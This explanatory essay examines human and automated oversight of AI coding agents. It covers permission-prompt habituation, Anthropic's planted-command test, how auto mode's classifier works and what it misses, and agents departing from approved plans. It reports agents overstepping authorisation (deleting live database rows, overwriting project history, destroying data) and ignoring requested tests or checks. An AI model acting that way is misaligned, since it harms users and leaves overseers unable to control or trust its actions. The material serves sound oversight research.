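Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The 97% approval rate alone cannot establish that, because an approval rate depends heavily on how many of the requests are harmless. If 3% of the prompts should have been refused, a perfect reviewer would have approved exactly 97%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the real requests it received, yet denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

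The figure also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. These users may have inspected the remaining prompts more carefully or stopped paying attention to them.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users engage with plans enough to object to them, but it doesn't measure the share of flawed plans they catch. A programmer may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, then accept another plan that contains a serious error. To calculate the share caught, someone would have to know which plans were flawed.

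The gap between 3% and 39% also does not measure the effect of frequency, because a plan contains many more choices that a programmer might dispute than a request to run the usual tests does.

### The planted command

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing for habituation by showing reviewers wrong proposals that the system will block before they do any harm. Counting how many of these proposals the reviewers notice measures detection directly.

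Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The researchers gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

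| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

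Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this kind of decline. But even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so a long run of prompts explains only part of the failure. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from other work, and some may not have understood the command.

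Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and those who saw it late, not a change measured in any one tester. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late or how the researchers chose when to show it. If testers who read less were more likely to get through 50 prompts, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the command late, and that would explain part of the decline.

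### A thousand prompts

Suppose a programmer is asked to approve 1,000 commands, five of which are dangerous, and approves 97% of them. The 30 they refuse could include all five dangerous commands or none, so the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands they catch. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and approve 99.5%.

The planted-command test gives more useful estimates:

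| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous commands stopped, on average | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, all sessions | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Classifier | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |

If the programmer refuses 30 prompts and catches dangerous commands at the testers' overall rate, about 29 of those refusals stop something harmless. If the programmer's chance of noticing each dangerous command is also independent of the others, there is a 48% chance that they stop none of the five. If the classifier's misses are independent too, it would let at least one of the five through 44% of the time.

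The 2026 paper *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. The rates above can illustrate this. If a reviewer sees all 1,000 prompts and stops 5% of the five dangerous commands, that is 0.25 commands on average. If software instead passes on only 20 prompts, including four of the five dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops 17% of those four, the average rises to 0.68, even though one dangerous command never reached the reviewer. Most of the dangerous commands still get through, so asking less often would not be enough by itself.

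### Reasons for caution

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they lost nothing if a file was deleted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and may have assumed that the study would not ask them to run anything harmful. People may refuse more often when their own projects are at risk. In Yan's experiment on standing rules, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. However, they saw only 18 prompts, and judging the purchase of a lounge pass takes less expertise than judging a shell command.

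Anthropic commissioned the test and also sells the automated alternative, a classifier it promotes partly because users who adopt it get more work done. The company doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell from the test how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. In his commentary on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

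Anthropic's data from real sessions point in the same direction as the test but are harder to interpret. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier reviewed actions. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have used them for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

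### Do reviewers change over time?

Independent researchers have found a similar trend in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by coding agents on GitHub during 2025. The table compares the first and last tenths of their 11,429 reviews, ordered by how many reviews each person had already done.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
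|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The change is smaller within individual reviewers. On average, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of a reviewer's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

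Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Fewer comments could also mean that there was less to criticise. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so reviewers did not have less code to read in each one.

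The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This sign is also unclear, because a reviewer could have spent a long delay studying the pull request, or could have left it overnight and then approved it in a minute.

Surveys provide more direct evidence about permission prompts, though it is self-reported. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so attention may fade less for risky requests than for routine ones.

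Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an action deleted a database or exposed a password.

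Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, but the survey cannot show what caused it.

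Some users may be watching the agent work instead of approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the real sessions logged for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and corrected it after it had finished even more often. Those later corrections come too late for an action that cannot be undone.

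Harm can follow when people stop using approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompting. In 31, the prompt did not show how the command would affect the files. Some reports had both problems. The study included only cases where something went wrong, so its counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

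### A model that answers the prompts

Several companies now let a model answer most permission prompts in the user's place. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, first published in March 2026, describes how it handles each action:

1. Harmless operations such as reading a file go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
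2. For other actions, a fast filter gives a yes or no without reasoning, and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it step by step.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The second look reduces false alarms but misses more overreach. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With both stages, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would stop about four of the 995 harmless commands in the example above.

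In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

A command can also have effects the user doesn't know about. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes cases where auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested, and the command also destroyed data.

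Other companies have made similar changes. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within an isolated environment and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system does not guarantee security. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar reviewer at Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These rates show how often the tools interrupt people but don't measure how many harmful actions they miss.

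Auto mode began as an option but became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall 2026, *PSA*). Users who had fixed a different setting kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions on the individual and team plans in most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, unless a setting changes this. The guide suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

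### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Customers are using these systems, and a single mistake can be damaging and hard to reverse. In March, the company had described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

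This advice can still make sense even though people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in the company's own test. The testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, while an engineer about to change a live database may face only one such decision that day. The engineer can spend ten minutes reading the command and confirming that a backup exists. Spending that long on each of 1,000 prompts would take about 167 hours.

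The engineer may also have information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions, to make it harder for the agent to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. An engineer can find out that a colleague is using the database, or that the backup failed last night.

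The case for human review of high-stakes changes therefore depends on reviewers having time, relevant knowledge and few other requests to answer. Anthropic did not test such reviewers, so its data don't measure their catch rate, which could be far above 13.6%.

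## Does an approved plan bind what the agent does next?

Even if an engineer spends ten minutes studying a proposed database change before approving it, the agent may make a different change. A plan is an instruction to a language model, and the model makes many more decisions while carrying it out.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller has noticed the wrong date and accepts a corrected plan, in which the agent will fly them out on 10 March and book the cheapest flight and hotel for under €600 in total. The agent finds a room at two rates, €321 with no refund and €339 with free cancellation. With the €240 flight, the trip stays under the limit at either rate. Because the plan calls for the cheapest option, the agent pays for the non-refundable room, which saves €18. A week later the organisers postpone the workshop, and the traveller loses the €321 even though the agent followed every step of the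 plan.

Let *E*(*p*) be the set of all ways to carry out plan *p*. Approving *p* means approving the outcome only if the traveller would accept everything in *E*(*p*) and the agent stays within it. The non-refundable booking is in *E*(*p*), because the plan left the cancellation terms open. Booking a hotel four kilometres from the workshop is outside *E*(*p*), because the limit was two. If the €240 fare sells out before the agent pays, the next flight costs €330, which brings the trip to €651 and leaves *E*(*p*) empty. The agent then has to stop or depart from the plan.

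A longer plan would close some of these gaps, but the agent would have to do most of the search before it could list every rate and fallback. Felder and colleagues draw on Lucy Suchman, who described plans as resources that people use while acting, not scripts that determine what they do. One practitioner they interviewed had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

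### How closely agents follow their plans

Coding agents leave a record of every action, called a trajectory, so researchers can measure departures. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 trajectories from an agent called SWE-agent, which ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Its main task was to fix 497 real bugs from a public benchmark. The standard plan had four steps:

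1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Fix the code.
4. Test the fix.

The researchers also removed the plan, dropped a step, added one, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five actions. They scored each trajectory as

*compliance* = ∛(*c* × *o* × *f*)

where *c* is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, *o* is the share that it first reached in the right order, and *f* falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the fix without any tests has done half the steps, so *c* and *o* are both 0.5, *f* is 1 and its compliance is 0.63.

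This measure is coarse. It would give the agent that booked the non-refundable room a perfect score of 1, because the agent searched, chose and booked in the right order.

Even so, agents often fell short of full compliance. These are the average scores when the agent received the plan again every five actions:

| Model | Share of steps carried out, solved tasks | Compliance, solved tasks | Compliance, unsolved tasks |
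|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons why an agent may depart from its plan. Nothing enforces the plan. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan may have less influence as error messages and file contents accumulate. Repeating the plan improved the success rate of all four models, which fits this explanation.

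Models also learn habits in training that can override the plan. When the plan put fixing the code before writing a test to reproduce the bug, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway. So when a user reorders the steps on the screen, the agent may still carry them out in the old order.

### Good plans, poor plans and useful departures

All four models solved more bugs with the standard plan than with none. DeepSeek-R1 benefited most, although it followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore help an agent that follows it only loosely.

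Liu and colleagues also conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan at all. Their poor plans left out either the test that reproduces the bug or the test of the fix. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the instruction to test its fix. But some of the harm came from formatting errors that had little to do with planning. When the plan lacked the step for reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 tasks. It made the same error on 413 tasks when the only change to the plan was a harmless request for a summary at the end.

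Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Without a plan, the four models together solved 96 tasks they had failed with the standard plan. Much of that was chance, but in 31 cases the model had failed all three attempts with the plan. The researchers found that the plan had often led the model to write a faulty test and then keep trying to pass it. With no plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug. It may also have reproduced the fix from its training data.

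Plan compliance had a statistically significant correlation with success in only two of the four models. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was also less likely to fix. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Between 78% and 86% of unmonitored trajectories, depending on the benchmark, showed some drift in behaviour, but some successful runs included work outside the plan that seemed productive. A tool that blocked every departure from the plan would therefore block some useful work.

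The plans Liu and colleagues tested were general workflows that SWE-agent's developers wrote and no user reviewed. A model might follow a specific instruction such as "fly on 10 March" more faithfully than "reproduce the bug". Newer models may also do better. In the Waypoint study, agents carried out most, but not all, of the changes that programmers added to the plans.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

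Departures from the plan matter less if someone checks the result, but approving a plan can make people less inclined to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. When reviewing an agent's finished work, five relied on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One reviewed the plan and objected to anything he disliked, but said of the work itself, "I don't care what it does in between." Another found checking every step too slow, so he built a sequence of specifications and task lists. He wanted task lists that the model could "blindly follow".

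Checking a plan is much quicker than reading code, and these developers had often put a lot of effort into the plan. But reviewing the plan instead of the code works only if the agent followed the plan. The interviews do not show how many errors developers missed this way, and not all of them worked like this. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on him to know what it did.

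An early check can weaken a later one enough to leave more errors than before. Suppose that 100 tasks contain ten errors in the plans and another ten that the agent makes while carrying them out. Reviewing the plans catches half of the plan errors and, by its nature, none of the others. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| Review | Errors present in the results | Share caught in the final check | Errors missed |
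|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Plan review and an equally careful final check | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| Plan review and a less careful final check | 15 | 30% | 10.5 |

With these numbers, reviewing the plans makes the whole process safer only if the final check still catches more than 47% of the errors that reach it. The calculation ignores the time saved by catching an error early, and a final check comes too late to undo the booking of a non-refundable room. Still, it shows why a high catch rate for flawed plans would not be enough to prove that plan review improves safety overall.

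### Watching the agent work

A person could also catch departures as they happen, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most developers looked at the agent's reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as when a run took unusually long. The researchers think one reason is that the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer said that after a correction "it doesn't get back on track", so he stopped the agent, rewrote the request and started again.

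In Anthropic's usage data on Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer actions individually than new users did, but interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may instead reflect people changing a setting to suit themselves. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, includes the company's caution that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The figures don't show whether users interrupted before or after any damage was done.

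In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people who watched an agent's reasoning as it ran found it illegible and struggled to pick out the key decisions. Anyone watching the Lisbon agent would have to spot "non-refundable" among pages of search results in the seconds before it paid.

### What should the agent report?

Short updates are easier to follow. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested them with 45 people in a mock-up of a car. A voice assistant took 26 or 45 seconds to handle requests such as finding an address in an email and adding a charging stop. It either stayed silent until it had finished or announced its steps and their results about every five seconds.

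People rated the assistant with updates as faster, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, although both versions took the same time. They also trusted it slightly more, by about 0.3 points, and found the tasks a little less demanding. In interviews, they said they wanted plenty of detail from a new assistant and less once it had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for anything unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky, such as emails, where one participant said "a lot can go wrong."

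The assistant followed a fixed script, so the experiment could not show whether updates help people notice a departure from the plan. If updates don't help, the extra trust could leave people worse off. The researchers also doubt that their findings apply to agents that work for many minutes, because constant updates would probably overwhelm people.

For longer tasks, it may be better to report only what has changed. People in another study of in-car agents, *When2Talk* (2026), wanted to hear at once about events that explained a change in the car's behaviour, and one said a short acknowledgement was enough. The traveller needs to know that the €240 flight has sold out, that the cheapest remaining trip costs €651, and that the agent has not booked anything, but not that it has opened a fourth hotel website.

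An agent can report a departure from the plan only if it recognises that it has departed. An agent that has misread "within two kilometres" will report that it found a suitable hotel. Ordinary software can compare the booking with the date, distance and price in the plan, but it cannot check terms that are not in the plan.

### Pausing and asking again

When a plan leaves choices open, the most direct way to deal with them is to run part of the plan and stop. If the agent searches for flights and hotels but pauses before paying, the traveller can approve a specific room, its price and its cancellation terms. Several practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they had their agents build software in small pieces and tested each one, because they didn't expect a plan to guarantee the result.

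Pauses may also help people keep track of what an agent is doing. Users of *Morae* (2025), an agent that stops when the user has a choice to make, rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's Operator. Morae also described each step aloud, so the pauses may not be the main reason for the difference.

Another option is for the agent to pause only when a premise of the plan fails. Felder and colleagues argue that a user who accepts a proposal permits it on its stated terms, and that a tool should ask again if those terms change. For the Lisbon trip, the plan could record three premises: the flight costs about €240, the room is within two kilometres, and the traveller can cancel it. Software would check them just before payment and ask the traveller only if one failed.

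Someone has to decide how large a change must be before the agent asks for approval again. Most travellers would not want to be asked about a €2 fare increase, and if they are asked about every small change, they will soon click "approve" without reading. A tolerance, such as €20 on the fare, would prevent most of those prompts. But the checks would still miss premises that nobody wrote down. If the plan did not mention cancellation, no check would fail when the agent chose the non-refundable rate.

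The agent also has to wait for the user's answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a version of the coding agent, released on 1 July 2026, that could settle a question alone and carry on if the user did not answer within about 60 seconds.

Even a person who answers may not be deciding independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis with choices that had more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time at most. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since the options could all be defensible. But if the Lisbon agent asks about the two room rates and recommends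 the cheaper one, the traveller may well agree without considering whether the workshop could move.

### Who is responsible when an approved plan goes wrong?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The person protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

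A review step can easily put a user in this position. The company's records show that the traveller saw the plan and pressed "accept", which looks like an informed decision about everything that followed. Whether it was one depends on what the plan showed and what the traveller could have changed:

| What went wrong | What the traveller approved | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
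| The flight lands after the workshop opens | A plan that showed the date | The traveller, by checking the programme, or the agent, by asking when the workshop starts |
| The room is non-refundable | A step that did not mention cancellation | The agent, by asking before it paid |
| The hotel is four kilometres away | A limit of two kilometres | The developer, by having software check the distance |

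The traveller bears a fair share of responsibility for the first error, because the date was on the screen and they could have corrected it. Blaming them for the distant hotel would make them a moral crumple zone, since they set the right limit and the agent ignored it. Responsibility for the non-refundable room is harder to judge. A frequent traveller might have known to ask about cancellation, but the developer knew the agent would have to choose a rate and could have made it ask every time. These are moral judgements, and a contract or court might divide the cost differently.

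Reviewing the plan instead of the code makes a reviewer's position worse. A developer who does this may still have to answer to colleagues for the code. If the agent departed from the plan, the developer is responsible for something they neither wrote nor read.

Better records would make it easier to assign blame fairly. Felder and colleagues want each commitment in a plan to stay linked to whoever introduced it and to evidence that the agent carried it out, or to a note of where it did not. They also want the record to separate the agent's own account from an independent check. A company that stores only the click on "accept" can prove what the user agreed to, but the user has no comparable evidence of what the agent then did.

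## Which changes to the review step make it more effective?

If people are responsible for the plans they approve, the review step should give them a good chance of noticing problems. Telling them to read carefully does little, so researchers have tried changing what reviewers have to do or what they see.

### Questions that interrupt the review

One approach, called a *cognitive forcing function*, is to make people answer a question before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such interruptions reduced over-reliance on an AI's recommendations, but that people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

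Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans in an experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks:

| Task | Error planted in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | A missing step |
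| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

GPT-4o had written all the plans in advance, along with drafts that followed them. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, went through the version of the review step assigned to their group, then rated them again and wrote feedback. The four versions were:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed when it wrote that step, either by picking from a list or by typing an answer.
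- **What-if (50 people):** choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
- **Control (60 people):** press "Proceed".

The questions had no right or wrong answers, so they could help only by making people look at the work again. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or, when there was none, reported no error.

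For the first step of the Lisbon plan, the assumptions question might offer "The workshop starts in the afternoon" as a possible answer, which would give the traveller a reason to check the programme. The what-if question would ask what happens if the traveller can't take the flight, and they could answer, without questioning the date, that they would miss the workshop. But in the experiment GPT-4o also wrote the list of possible assumptions, and a model that did not account for the opening time may leave it off the list.

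Participants saw the finished draft as well as the plan, so the experiment does not show what they would have noticed from the plan alone. In a separate interview study, five of 12 people looked mainly at the draft first.

### Did the assumptions question help?

The paper concludes that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". People in that group accepted flawed work least often, and people in the what-if group accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, the what-if question may have increased it, or both.

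A second analysis makes the claim harder to assess. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants. In this model, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were 45% of the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). The control group's adjusted accuracy was 52%, or odds of 1.08, so the assumptions group's odds were 0.49, which corresponds to an accuracy of 33%. Taken at face value, this would mean the question made people much worse at reviewing.

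Adjusting for other factors can change a result, but here it turned the order of the groups upside down:

| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy in the paper | Adjusted accuracy if the model counted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The order of the tasks also flipped, with people less accurate on tasks with planted errors before adjustment but more accurate on them in the model. The model also links open-minded thinking to worse reviewing. Yet the paper describes the adjusted results as consistent with the unadjusted ones, and its appendix says the assumptions question made wrong judgements less likely. These discrepancies would make sense if the outcome in the model were inaccurate feedback where the paper says accurate. The last column of the table shows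 what the figures would then mean. The paper does not mention such a reversal, so this is only a possible explanation.

If the coding was reversed, the assumptions question's advantage over the control group would be significant (*p* = 0.002), which is stronger evidence than the headline comparison provides. If it was not, the adjusted model contradicts the paper's main claim. The appendix also gives *p* = 0.33 for the same comparison after a correction for multiple tests, a much bigger change than such a correction should make. For now, the unadjusted results favour the assumptions question over the what-if question, but they don't show that it works better than a "Proceed" button.

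### What people found helpful

According to the paper's abstract, users also found the what-if question more helpful, but in the detailed results its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the assumptions question. Participants rated the combination of both questions significantly more helpful than either one alone, so a designer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have chosen it. But the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and people found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions question.

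The 12 interviewees tried the control version and both single questions. Six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. One interviewee, who had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking, used the assumptions question to find a step that relied on information missing from the source material. Another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Both questions often sent people back to the source material, including some who had hardly looked at it before. That may be their most useful effect, since people can't see many errors by reading only the plan.

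The evidence for a related method is clearer. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which students had to justify in writing why they adopted an AI's suggestions for revising academic text. This made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. However, some students lacked the knowledge to judge the suggestions, and others wrote superficial justifications. A traveller asked to justify accepting the Lisbon flight could likewise write "It is on the day of the workshop" and feel they had checked the flight.

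Forced questions may also lose their effect with repetition. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about getting into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because an agent constantly asked for confirmation.

### A plan designed for review

That interview was one of the ten that Waypoint is based on. Several of the practitioners interviewed admitted to skimming plans, and the format of the plans made review harder. One had to refer to steps in a plan where each numbered list restarted at 1. Another struggled with hundreds of lines in a terminal window. A third had started typing comments into the plan file and asking the agent to "check my comments".

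Waypoint does not make people confirm every assumption. It treats each one as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it, and tries to direct their attention to the ones most likely to matter. To do this, the agent has to label each important assumption with the kind of support it has. A travel plan in the same format might look like this:

| Support | Assumption in the Lisbon plan |
|---|---|
| Evidence the agent has seen | The workshop is on 11 and 12 March, as the request says |
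| A claim from a named source | The hotel is 1.4 kilometres from the venue, according to its website |
| A check planned for later | The flight will still cost about €240 when the agent pays |
| None | The workshop starts after noon |

When an assumption has no support and no planned check, the agent must state what would happen if the assumption were false. For the last row, that might be "The traveller will miss the opening session". The plan also lists what the agent read and which sources it could not reach, so a reviewer can see that the agent never opened the workshop programme.

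Other parts of the plan show the agent's main decisions, the alternatives it rejected, and any departure from the request or from normal practice. Each phase ends with tests. Some tests list a command and its expected result. Others, such as whether a page looks right, need human judgement, and the agent is not allowed to mark these as passed. Details that only the agent needs are collapsed. Reviewers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test. Waypoint saves every round of changes.

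The agent rereads its draft for assumptions it used but did not state. It can still miss some, and a plan with a neat list of assumptions may look more complete than it is.

### What developers did with it

Sixteen developers compared Waypoint with an ordinary plan mode. On average, they rated their control at 4.13 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.25 with the ordinary mode. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint (3.81 compared with 3.13). Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

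The developers also asked for different things. Felder and colleagues split their comments and messages into individual requests and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Change what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Choose how to build it | 7 | 6 |
| Ask for clarification | 11 | 17 |
| Ask for more detail | 3 | 8 |
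| Change the plan's wording or layout | 12 | 7 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approve part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

With Waypoint, people spent less of their effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to test it. They left 56 comments but edited the text directly only twice. The spreadsheet users also rarely edited their plan, though they valued being able to. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no requests.

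Part of the increase in requests probably arose because a Waypoint plan already lists tests and offers a way to add more, and because developers watched a tutorial on the tool's features before using it. Nobody had planted errors, so the increase is also not evidence that developers found more of them.

Review took about ten minutes longer with Waypoint (18.0 minutes compared with 8.2). Developers asked for the same number of revisions in both modes (21), so extra rounds of revision don't explain the difference. The extra time would be worthwhile if it prevented one wasted eight-hour day in about every 50 plans. It may not be worthwhile for a small bug fix, and one developer said he would use Waypoint for a new feature but return to the faster mode for a small fix.

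### Did the agents keep to the plans?

The researchers traced the developers' requests from the accepted plans to the finished code. Of the 51 requests that an agent could carry out and the researchers could assess, 33 were in Waypoint plans and 18 were in ordinary plans.

| Result | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' requests carried out | 11 of 18 (61%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
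| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Implementations that caused a new test failure | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Average time to write the code | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The gap in requests carried out is large, but nearly all of it comes from requests about checking. Of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plans, six were for tests, a final check or delivery in small stages, and one concerned the structure of the code. In one of the six, a developer had asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement, and the agent never did.

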